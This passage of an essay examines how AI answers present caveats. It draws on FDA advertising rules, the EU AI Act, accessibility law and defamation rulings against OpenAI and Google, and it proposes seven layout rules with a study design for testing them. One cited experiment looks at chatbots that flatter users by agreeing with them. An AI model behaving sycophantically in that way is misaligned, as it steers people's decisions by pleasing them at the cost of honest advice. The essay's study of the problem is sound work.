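The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set more exact rules, but only for television and radio advertisements for prescription drugs. These must include a "major statement" of the main side effects and of the conditions in which people shouldn't take the drug. A law that Congress passed in 2007, quoted in FDA slides (2024), requires advertisers to present this statement in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner". The FDA defined that phrase in *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023), and advertisers had to comply from 20 November 2024, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *I Can See Clearly Now*.

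The rule has five standards. The words must be easy to understand. The spoken part must be at least as easy to follow as the rest of the advertisement in volume, articulation and pace. On television, the key terms must also appear as text as they are spoken. The size, contrast and position of that text must make it easy to read. During the statement, the advertisement can't contain sounds or pictures likely to interfere with understanding it.

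The second standard compares the risk information with the rest of the advertisement, so an advertiser can't speak the benefits slowly and rush through the risks. An equivalent rule for AI answers would forbid a caveat in paler type than the answer, which is close to what Tom Bishop of Anthony Nolan asked Google for. The third standard requires the warning to be both spoken and shown. The voter with a screen reader doesn't get that help from a notice that her software reads out only if she looks for it.

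Under the FDA's rule, a patient who sees a television advertisement for a blood thinner should hear about the risk of bleeding and read about it at the same time. If she later asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with the drug, the rule doesn't apply, and the warning can be at the end of a sentence that her phone cuts off.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a labelling law for AI answers. *You Talkin' to Me*, a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes it as four separate obligations, several of which can apply to the same product. All four obligations are now in effect.

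| Who has to act | What they have to do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of AI systems that interact with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output in a form that software can detect | 2 August 2026; for systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
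| Organisations that use emotion recognition or sort people by biometric data | Inform the people concerned | 2 August 2026 |
| Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text about matters of public interest | Disclose the use of AI, with exceptions such as text that an editor has reviewed | 2 August 2026 |

The later date in the second row comes from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that also postponed other parts of the Act. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that the amendments left most of Article 50 on schedule.

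Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* summarises the article's final paragraph as a duty to give people this information in a "clear and distinguishable manner", in an accessible format, and no later than their first interaction with the system or first exposure to the content. The European Commission published guidelines on the article in July 2026. According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, these are not binding, but they will shape what regulators expect. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

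None of the four obligations in Article 50 concerns errors. They are meant to help people recognise AI and so reduce deception and manipulation, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). The heading "AI Overview" and the label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" are the kind of information the article covers, but OpenAI could delete the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" without breaching Article 50. Elsewhere, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to state how accurate those systems are, but they give this information to the organisation using the system. A general chatbot isn't a high-risk system by default.

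The requirement to mark output does not directly help readers, because the mark is meant for software. Telling people that they are dealing with AI may not make them careful either, and readers who trust AI summaries may even take the label as a recommendation. A single notice at the first interaction can satisfy the article, but an error may appear months later, as it can after Apple's warning at set-up.

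### Accessibility law

The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive of 2019, has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers a list of products and services, including computers, smartphones and their operating systems, e-readers, consumer banking and online shopping. Very small service companies are exempt, and service providers may keep using older equipment until 28 June 2030.

Chatbots are not listed by name, so the Act's effect on AI answers depends on where people read them. Apple's notification summaries are part of a phone's operating system, so the Act should cover them on phones that reached the market after the start date. A shop's or bank's chatbot probably counts as part of the service. For a general chatbot, the page where people buy a subscription seems to count as online shopping, but it is less clear that the conversation does.

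Products on the list must let people magnify what is on the screen, and must offer an alternative wherever they use colour to convey information. Websites and apps must be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, the four principles behind the WCAG criteria. These rules can make a caveat readable if a company shows one, but they don't require the company to show it.

In the United States, the obligations depend on who runs the website. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local governments, whose websites and apps must meet WCAG 2.1 Level AA. In April 2026, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* extended the deadlines by a year. Governments serving 50,000 people or more now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones and special districts have until 26 April 2028. The old deadline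 of 24 April 2026 would have required large counties to make their election pages accessible before the November midterms.

The rule also covers what governments offer through outside suppliers, according to Jackson Lewis' *DOJ Extends Public Entities' Compliance Deadline for ADA-Related Website Accessibility* (2026). A county that buys a chatbot to answer voters' questions is therefore responsible for making it accessible. The same article notes that the extension didn't change the Department of Health and Human Services' separate deadline in May 2026. That department's rule applies to organisations that receive its funding, such as hospitals.

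Private companies such as OpenAI and Google come under Title III, which covers businesses open to the public. It sets no technical standard for websites, and American courts disagree about whether it covers businesses that exist only online. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) treats a Title III rule as something the department might propose. For now, the voter with the screen reader has a clearer right to an accessible page from her county than to an accessible answer from ChatGPT.

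### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist named Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. The summary falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

Riehl had more warning than a small-print disclaimer. OpenAI's terms of use, quoted in a commentary by AEI, an American think tank, required users to "evaluate Output for accuracy". The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open Riehl's link to the lawsuit, and gave the false information only after further questions. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* adds that ChatGPT told him the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things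 up, and he served on the foundation's board. He found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and never published it.

Law professor Eric Goldman sets out Cason's three grounds in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. First, the output wasn't defamatory, because a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact "without attempting to verify it". Second, OpenAI wasn't at fault. As a public figure, Walters had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

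OpenAI's notices helped it on the first two grounds. They were part of the reason a reasonable reader would have doubted the output, and Cason counted OpenAI's warnings to users, along with its work to reduce errors, as evidence against actual malice. It is impossible to tell how much the notices mattered by themselves, since the lawsuit would have failed without them, if only because Walters claimed no loss. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much, but he points out that if notices are enough to defeat such claims, lawsuits of this kind will not succeed.

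Walters had already argued in a brief that libel law would be very different if "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were a defence. In the brief, which Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes, he compared OpenAI to a gossip who starts by admitting that the story may not be true.

In terms of the harm formula, Riehl did everything a caveat can prompt a reader to do. He noticed the warnings, checked the answer and found the error. Few readers are in his position. The voter who reads "November 4", for example, gets no message that the chatbot couldn't open a page, and has no seat on the election board. A court that asked what a reasonable reader in her position would believe might well reach a different result.

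### Rulings in Delaware and Germany

Google relied on the Georgia ruling when Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued it in Delaware. He alleges that its chatbots repeatedly invented accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case. She has not found Google liable or decided whether the allegations are true, because a Delaware court must accept them as true at this stage.

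Google argued that no reasonable person would rely on the answers because it warned users about their accuracy, and that the warnings counted against actual malice. Adams declined to consider the warnings yet because she had no evidence of whether they were prominent at the time, how Google worded them, or whether and how users who asked about Starbuck saw them. Cason had that information because she ruled after both sides had gathered evidence.

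Two other differences could weaken the same defence in Delaware even if Google proves what its users saw. Delaware law doesn't require the recipient of a false statement to have believed it, so doubts like Riehl's matter less. Starbuck also alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department before the statements at issue appeared, and that the company did nothing. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is a weak defence against a claim that the company ignored a report of a specific mistake.

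LG München I, the Munich court that ruled against Google in May, accepted that users may be able to check an AI Overview against its links, and may know that they should. It still held that a company remains liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. The court drew on older rulings about people who read only the front page of a newspaper. Under those rulings, a false headline can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it, provided the headline makes sense by itself, as an AI Overview does.

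The judges observed that the overviews contained no hint of unreliability, so readers had no reason to check them. A visible caveat would have removed that part of the reasoning but not the main rule about liability. Press accounts sometimes go beyond the judgment, as when ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the court had found a disclaimer insufficient. Google said it would appeal.

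A Berlin court took a different view four days later. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison, reports that the judges thought users understand an AI summary as a digest of other people's websites, and declined to treat it as the search company's own commercial communication. That case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings don't directly conflict, but the courts made different assumptions about how readers understand the same kind of page.

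### Protection for the company and protection for the reader

A warning can help a company in court even if it doesn't change what users do. Under Cason's reasoning, OpenAI benefited from having warned Riehl, and nobody had to show that such warnings work. The trial in which ChatGPT's notice had no clear effect on medical students would therefore not have weakened OpenAI's defence. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, warn that suppliers may also use the fine print in their own terms, which they can change at any time, to settle open legal questions in their favour.

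The size of the gap depends on the legal test. If a court asks only whether the company gave a warning, a caveat that few readers notice protects the company as well as one that most notice. The FTC's test and Adams's questions about prominence would both favour the more visible caveat, giving a company a legal reason to put its caveat where more readers will notice it.

A company may also have a reason to avoid an effective notice. The Munich judges remarked that the overviews would lose much of their usefulness if everyone treated them as unreliable and checked every link. A faint, permanent notice avoids this problem because it hardly interrupts anyone, and the company can still cite it in court.

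In defamation, the person harmed never sees the warning. OpenAI's warnings reached Riehl, but Walters was the one accused of embezzlement. The warnings protected Walters only because Riehl checked the answer. Starbuck alleges that 2.8 million people received false statements about him, and some of them may not have checked.

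## A proposed presentation standard for AI answers

The law leaves most decisions about the layout of an AI answer to the company that shows it. The seven rules below are a proposal for making those decisions, and they build on the evidence about search pages, notifications, enlarged text, screen readers and product warnings. No regulator or standards body has adopted them. A high-stakes answer is one where acting on an error could cause harm that is serious or hard to undo, such as an answer about a drug dose or a voting deadline.

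1. An exception that could change what the reader does is in the same sentence as the advice it limits.
2. No ellipsis, button or box separates a claim from its condition, at any text size.
3. A high-stakes answer has a caveat that tells the reader what to check and where. On a phone, the main claim and the caveat both fit on the first screen at 100 and at 200 percent text size.
4. Colour, icons, type style and hover effects never carry a meaning that the words leave out.
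5. Each important claim has a link that names its source. One tap or one key press opens it, and a screen reader reaches it straight after the claim.
6. A summary of somebody else's text names the machine as its author, in words, every time.
7. Only high-stakes answers get the specific caveat. Other answers have just the standing notice, and the company publishes its list of high-stakes topics.

An outsider can check all seven with a phone, a screen reader and a list of test questions.

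### What design guides already recommend

Software companies have published guides that address some of the same issues. The most detailed is the *AI Notice Base Concept*, which the German business software company SAP makes mandatory for its own interfaces. It sorts decisions into four levels by complexity and by how much damage a mistake would do. A temporary message is enough for the lower two levels, but designers must embed a label in the result itself for the upper two. SAP also requires teams to assess each decision separately, because one application can contain both trivial and dangerous ones. Rule 7 applies the same idea to chatbots. SAP's sample wording, "Generated with AI. Verify before use", is less useful because it doesn't tell people what to verify.

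Other guides give better advice on wording. Wikimedia's *Writing for machine-assisted experiences*, for the teams behind Wikipedia, gives a pattern for telling people that the output can be wrong, how it can be wrong, and what they can do. Google's *Explainability + Trust* recommends that a running app use "our run route recommendations don't include street light data" rather than "Be careful on your evening run." Shape of AI's *Caveat*, from a library of AI interface patterns, suggests "Check dates for accuracy" but advises designers to assume that people will ignore the caveat.

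*Disclaimer*, from the insurance software company Guidewire, puts the notice at the bottom of the region it describes and rules out a footer for the whole page. That works for a card of three or four lines, but a reader who has enlarged the text may have to scroll to the third screen to see the notice under a long answer.

Two recommendations would cause trouble for people who listen to answers or rarely open pop-ups. Google suggests that an assistant with both a voice and a screen could show an explanation on the screen without speaking it, so a blind listener would miss it. IBM's *Carbon for AI* puts an identical label on every item that AI produced and keeps the explanation in a pop-over that opens on request. This keeps the page tidy, but people can easily stop noticing a label that is the same everywhere. The keyboard design is good, though, because people can reach the label with the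 Tab key and open it with Enter or Space, according to IBM's *AI label*. Rule 5 requires this kind of access for sources.

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI* gives the most attention to testing. It asks product teams whether people with accessibility needs can review AI answers, and warns that many measures against overreliance can backfire. Microsoft's *Make clear how well a system can do what it can do* gives the same warning and presents Google's notice "Generative AI is experimental" as an example to learn from. Google bases its own guide partly on dozens of user studies but keeps their details private, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is.

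### How strong the evidence is for each rule

The table uses three grades for the evidence behind each rule. "Tested" means researchers showed people wrong AI answers in an experiment and counted how many they rejected. "Inferred" means the rule is based on evidence about where people look or how they respond to other warnings. "Reasoned" means no measurement of readers directly supports the rule.

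| Rule | Grade | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exception in the same sentence | Inferred | More of Frantz's students read a precaution inside the directions (82 percent) than in a separate section (48 percent) |
| 2. No cut between claim and condition | Reasoned | A cut can turn a correct answer about ibuprofen into a dangerous one |
| 3. Specific caveat on the first screen | Inferred | People look far more at what is above the fold, and follow explicit precautions more than vague ones |
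| 4. No meaning in colour or hover alone | Reasoned | Screen readers normally don't announce colour, and phones have no hover |
| 5. Named link, one action away | Tested, for links in general | People rejected 32 percent of wrong answers with links and 22 percent without |
| 6. Machine named as author | Reasoned | Apple's false headlines appeared under the BBC's name |
| 7. Strong treatment for high stakes only | Inferred | People heed a repeated warning less and less |

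Only one rule has been tested in the right kind of experiment. That evidence supports providing links, but nobody seems to have compared opening them with one tap and with two.

### Objections to the rules on exceptions and cuts

Full medical advice can have half a dozen exceptions, too many to fit in one readable sentence. Unlike a medicine bottle, a chatbot can avoid this by first asking whether the person takes any other medicine. A search page could put the most dangerous exceptions in the same sentence as the advice and the rest in the caveat. In the master's thesis on product labels, people more often forgot a precaution they had read in the directions than one under a warning heading. Under these rules, a high-stakes answer would have both the exception in the sentence and a separate caveat, though no one has tested the combination.

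A notification has limited room, so a ban on cutting text off may leave no space for the advice. The app can then show a shorter but complete sentence, or only a message that the answer is ready. On a full page, the drawback is extra length, and there is little evidence on how length affects readers. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge 15 AI answers to reasoning questions, seven of them with planted errors. They estimated that people rejected 25 percent of the wrong answers when the text was short, 54 percent when it was of medium length and 31 percent when it was long. This suggests that making answers very short doesn't help people reject wrong ones. But there were only two or three wrong answers at each length, so the differences may come from the questions.

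### Objections to the caveat

People can notice a specific warning, believe it and carry on as before, which should worry supporters of rule 3. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension in which a second AI model, by default from a different company, checks every chatbot reply. If it finds a problem, such as overconfidence or a claim that may be made up, it adds a flag below the reply and highlights the passage. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the extension for two weeks. Nearly all reported being more aware of the risks, but the researchers found no clear change in how they used their chatbots.

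*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found much the same with flattery. Participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. A label disclosing this tendency slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot (by 0.18 standard deviations for moral trust) but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. A label disclosing only that it was an AI had no detectable effect on any outcome.

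Given these results, a caveat alone is unlikely to do much. The results are weaker evidence about a caveat that names a fact to check and has a link beside it. Some questions, such as whether to forgive a friend, have no official page to check. In the two-week study, people used chatbots for their own everyday tasks, so nobody knew how many errors there were to catch. If a caveat works, it will probably be by making the next step easy, so rule 3 depends heavily on rule 5.

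A caveat's position may matter less than the gaze data suggest. In Todkar's small survey, a banner above a text about AI did no better than no caveat. Participants only rated their own reactions, but the result doesn't support the idea that moving a caveat to the top is enough.

Clutter is a fair complaint on a small screen, especially when the content is enlarged to 200 percent, but a vague line may still take effort to read. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read news articles with notices about AI's part in writing them. One-line notices led to longer fixations and more eye movements, while detailed notices added no measurable burden. The researchers suspect that the short notices left readers wondering what the AI had done. These notices were about authorship, so the finding may not apply to notices about errors.

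### Objections to separating high-stakes answers

The software that picks out high-stakes answers will miss some, and a reader may take the missing caveat as a sign of safety. The extension by Elangovan and colleagues risks this more directly, because it also shows people a message when it finds no issues. The proposed rules never allow an all-clear mark, and they keep the standing notice on every answer. A company can also put the caveat on more answers than need it. If a tenth of answers get the caveat when only a twentieth need it, readers still see it a tenth as often as a notice under every answer.

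In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79 percent thought it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health, compared with 42 percent for role-play and games. When Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the research in June 2026, none of the studies they covered had varied the subject to see whether it alone makes people more careful. Warren and colleagues have since done this in an experiment, where people who saw a sign of confidence rated medical answers 3.60 out of 5 for accuracy and answers about gardening and physics about 3.74. So the subject alone makes people a little warier of medical answers, but a difference of 0.14 points won't protect many of them from a dose five times too high.

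### Objections to the rules on sources, marks and authorship

Most people never open a source, and Microsoft warns that simply showing sources can make people trust an answer more. Warren and colleagues interviewed someone who had followed a chatbot's links to websites that didn't exist. A company can catch such links before the answer appears by checking that each page opens and contains the figure or date it is cited for. The link can then open at the exact sentence, so that readers can check it in seconds. In the same survey, reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common ways of checking an answer, while asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common. The rule therefore supports something people say they already do.

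Putting words beside every coloured mark also adds clutter, but not much if only doubtful sentences have marks. A word such as "unsupported" takes about a third of a second to hear at 200 words a minute.

Apple already applies the principle behind the rule on authorship to publishers on Apple News, asking them to identify AI-written articles in the byline or co-byline. Lock screens have limited space for a label on a notification summary, but "AI summary of 3 BBC alerts" takes only 26 characters. SAP goes further and recommends adding a line to any text that people copy, so that the notice stays with it.

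Stating that an AI wrote an answer will probably not help people catch errors, since the plain AI label had no detectable effect in the flattery experiment. The reason to state it is that a false headline shouldn't appear to come from an organisation that never wrote it.

### One health answer before and after

Suppose someone with a sore back asks whether she can take ibuprofen. She takes warfarin but doesn't mention it. The app puts the 221-character answer from the truncation example, which ends with the warfarin exception, in a six-line box with a "Show more" button. The source is cited as a small number, and the standing notice is under the text box. The phone shows 28 lines of 42 characters at the default text size and 14 lines of 21 characters at 200 percent.

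Under the rules, the answer would read:

> Most adults can take ibuprofen for a sore back, but not if they take a blood thinner such as warfarin or have had a stomach ulcer.
>
> NHS ibuprofen advice
>
> Check this with a pharmacist if you are pregnant, have asthma or take any medicine.
>
> If none of these applies to you, you can take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day with food, for up to ten days. Check the dose on the packet.

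The second paragraph is a link that opens the relevant passage.

| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, 100% text | All six lines are visible, with warfarin in the last one | The exception is in the first three lines, and the pharmacist caveat ends on line 7 of 28 |
| Phone, 200% text | The box ends at "to three times a day", and both exceptions are behind "Show more" | The exception, link and pharmacist caveat fill 11 of the 14 lines, and the dose runs on to a second screen |
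| Screen reader, 200 words a minute | She hears the dose after 7 seconds and "warfarin" after 14, if she is still listening | She hears "warfarin" after 5 seconds, then the link and the caveat, and the dose last |

At 200 percent, the old layout shows the warfarin patient a dose and no reason to doubt it. In the new layout, the first sentence warns her. But the new answer is longer, taking up 11 lines instead of 6 at the default size and about 23 seconds of speech instead of 14. Someone to whom no exceptions apply and who wants only the dose has to wait for it, and at 200 percent has to scroll.

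The layout also has to work when the model makes an error. If the model wrote 400 mg instead of 200, the reader could not tell from the wording that the dose was doubled. The last sentence sends her to the packet, which she will probably have in her hand, so checking takes almost no effort, unlike searching for a reliable medical page. An error in the first sentence is more dangerous. If the model left out blood thinners, the warfarin patient's only protection would be the pharmacist caveat, which many people in her position would ignore.

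### A test of the rules

To find out whether the rules work, researchers would have to plant errors and count how many people catch them. Participants would sign up for a study of how useful a chatbot is, so that they don't look for mistakes, and would learn the real purpose afterwards. Each would do seven tasks, such as working out when to vote or what painkiller a fictional patient can take, with one AI answer per task. Software would randomly choose one of the seven answers to be wrong, a rate close to the 14 percent measured for voting questions.

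The errors need to look like real ones. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) offers a method, in which researchers put plausible mistakes, including invented facts and outdated information, into a chatbot's answers during realistic tasks, then measured how far the mistakes reached people's final work. The study by Friedman and colleagues is a less suitable model. It asked people directly whether each answer was correct, and nearly half of the answers were wrong. It also changed only the conclusion of the wrong answers, so that the conclusion no longer matched the reasoning above it, a clue that an outdated deadline would not give.

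Software would randomly assign each person to the old layout or the new one. It would also randomly assign sighted people to text at 100 or 200 percent, if they are comfortable with both sizes. Screen reader users would form their own group, and software would randomise only their layout, since nobody can learn to use a screen reader well for one experiment.

A participant catches the error if her decision avoids it and she can explain what was wrong. Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording doubt, attempted checks and successful checks separately, which would show where a layout fails. If people open the link and still get the date wrong, for example, the caveat got them to check but the source page didn't help them find the right date. Trust ratings can't replace these counts, because in *Critical or Compliant?* they mostly reflected whether people agreed with the model's verdict.

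The number of participants depends on the size of the improvement that the test should be able to detect. Suppose the old layout has a catch rate of 20 percent and the new one 30 percent. That is about the difference links made in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. For each group:

**n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70)]² ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 293**

The 0.25 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power). If each person judges one wrong answer, testing two layouts under three settings would take about 1,760 people, including 586 who use screen readers. That many would be hard to recruit. With only 100 screen reader users for each layout, the test could reliably detect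 a rise from 20 to about 38 percent, but nothing much smaller.

Giving each participant more wrong answers would reduce the number of participants needed, but less than proportionally, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. It would also make participants suspicious.

Measuring false alarms takes a larger sample than measuring errors caught. Per 1,000 answers, if the catch rate rises by 10 points, people catch 14 more of the 140 errors. If the false alarm rate rises by just 1.6 points, they reject 14 more of the 860 correct answers, which would cancel the benefit if both mistakes were equally bad. Detecting that rise, say from 10 to 11.6 percent, would take about 5,900 judgments of correct answers per group, and 293 people judging six each provide only about 1,760.

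The sample is large enough for high-stakes answers. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the benefit disappears only when false alarms rise by 8 points, and about 290 judgments per group are enough to detect that. The test could show whether the new layout is worthwhile for questions about medicines, but not for questions about film release dates. It needs to count false alarms because, as Bo and colleagues found, measures that reduce overreliance generally don't help people tell good advice from bad.

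A single session would also overstate how well any new caveat works, because participants wouldn't have had time to get used to it. The researchers should have the same people use their assigned layout for several more weeks, keep planting errors and correcting them after each task, and then measure the catch rate again.
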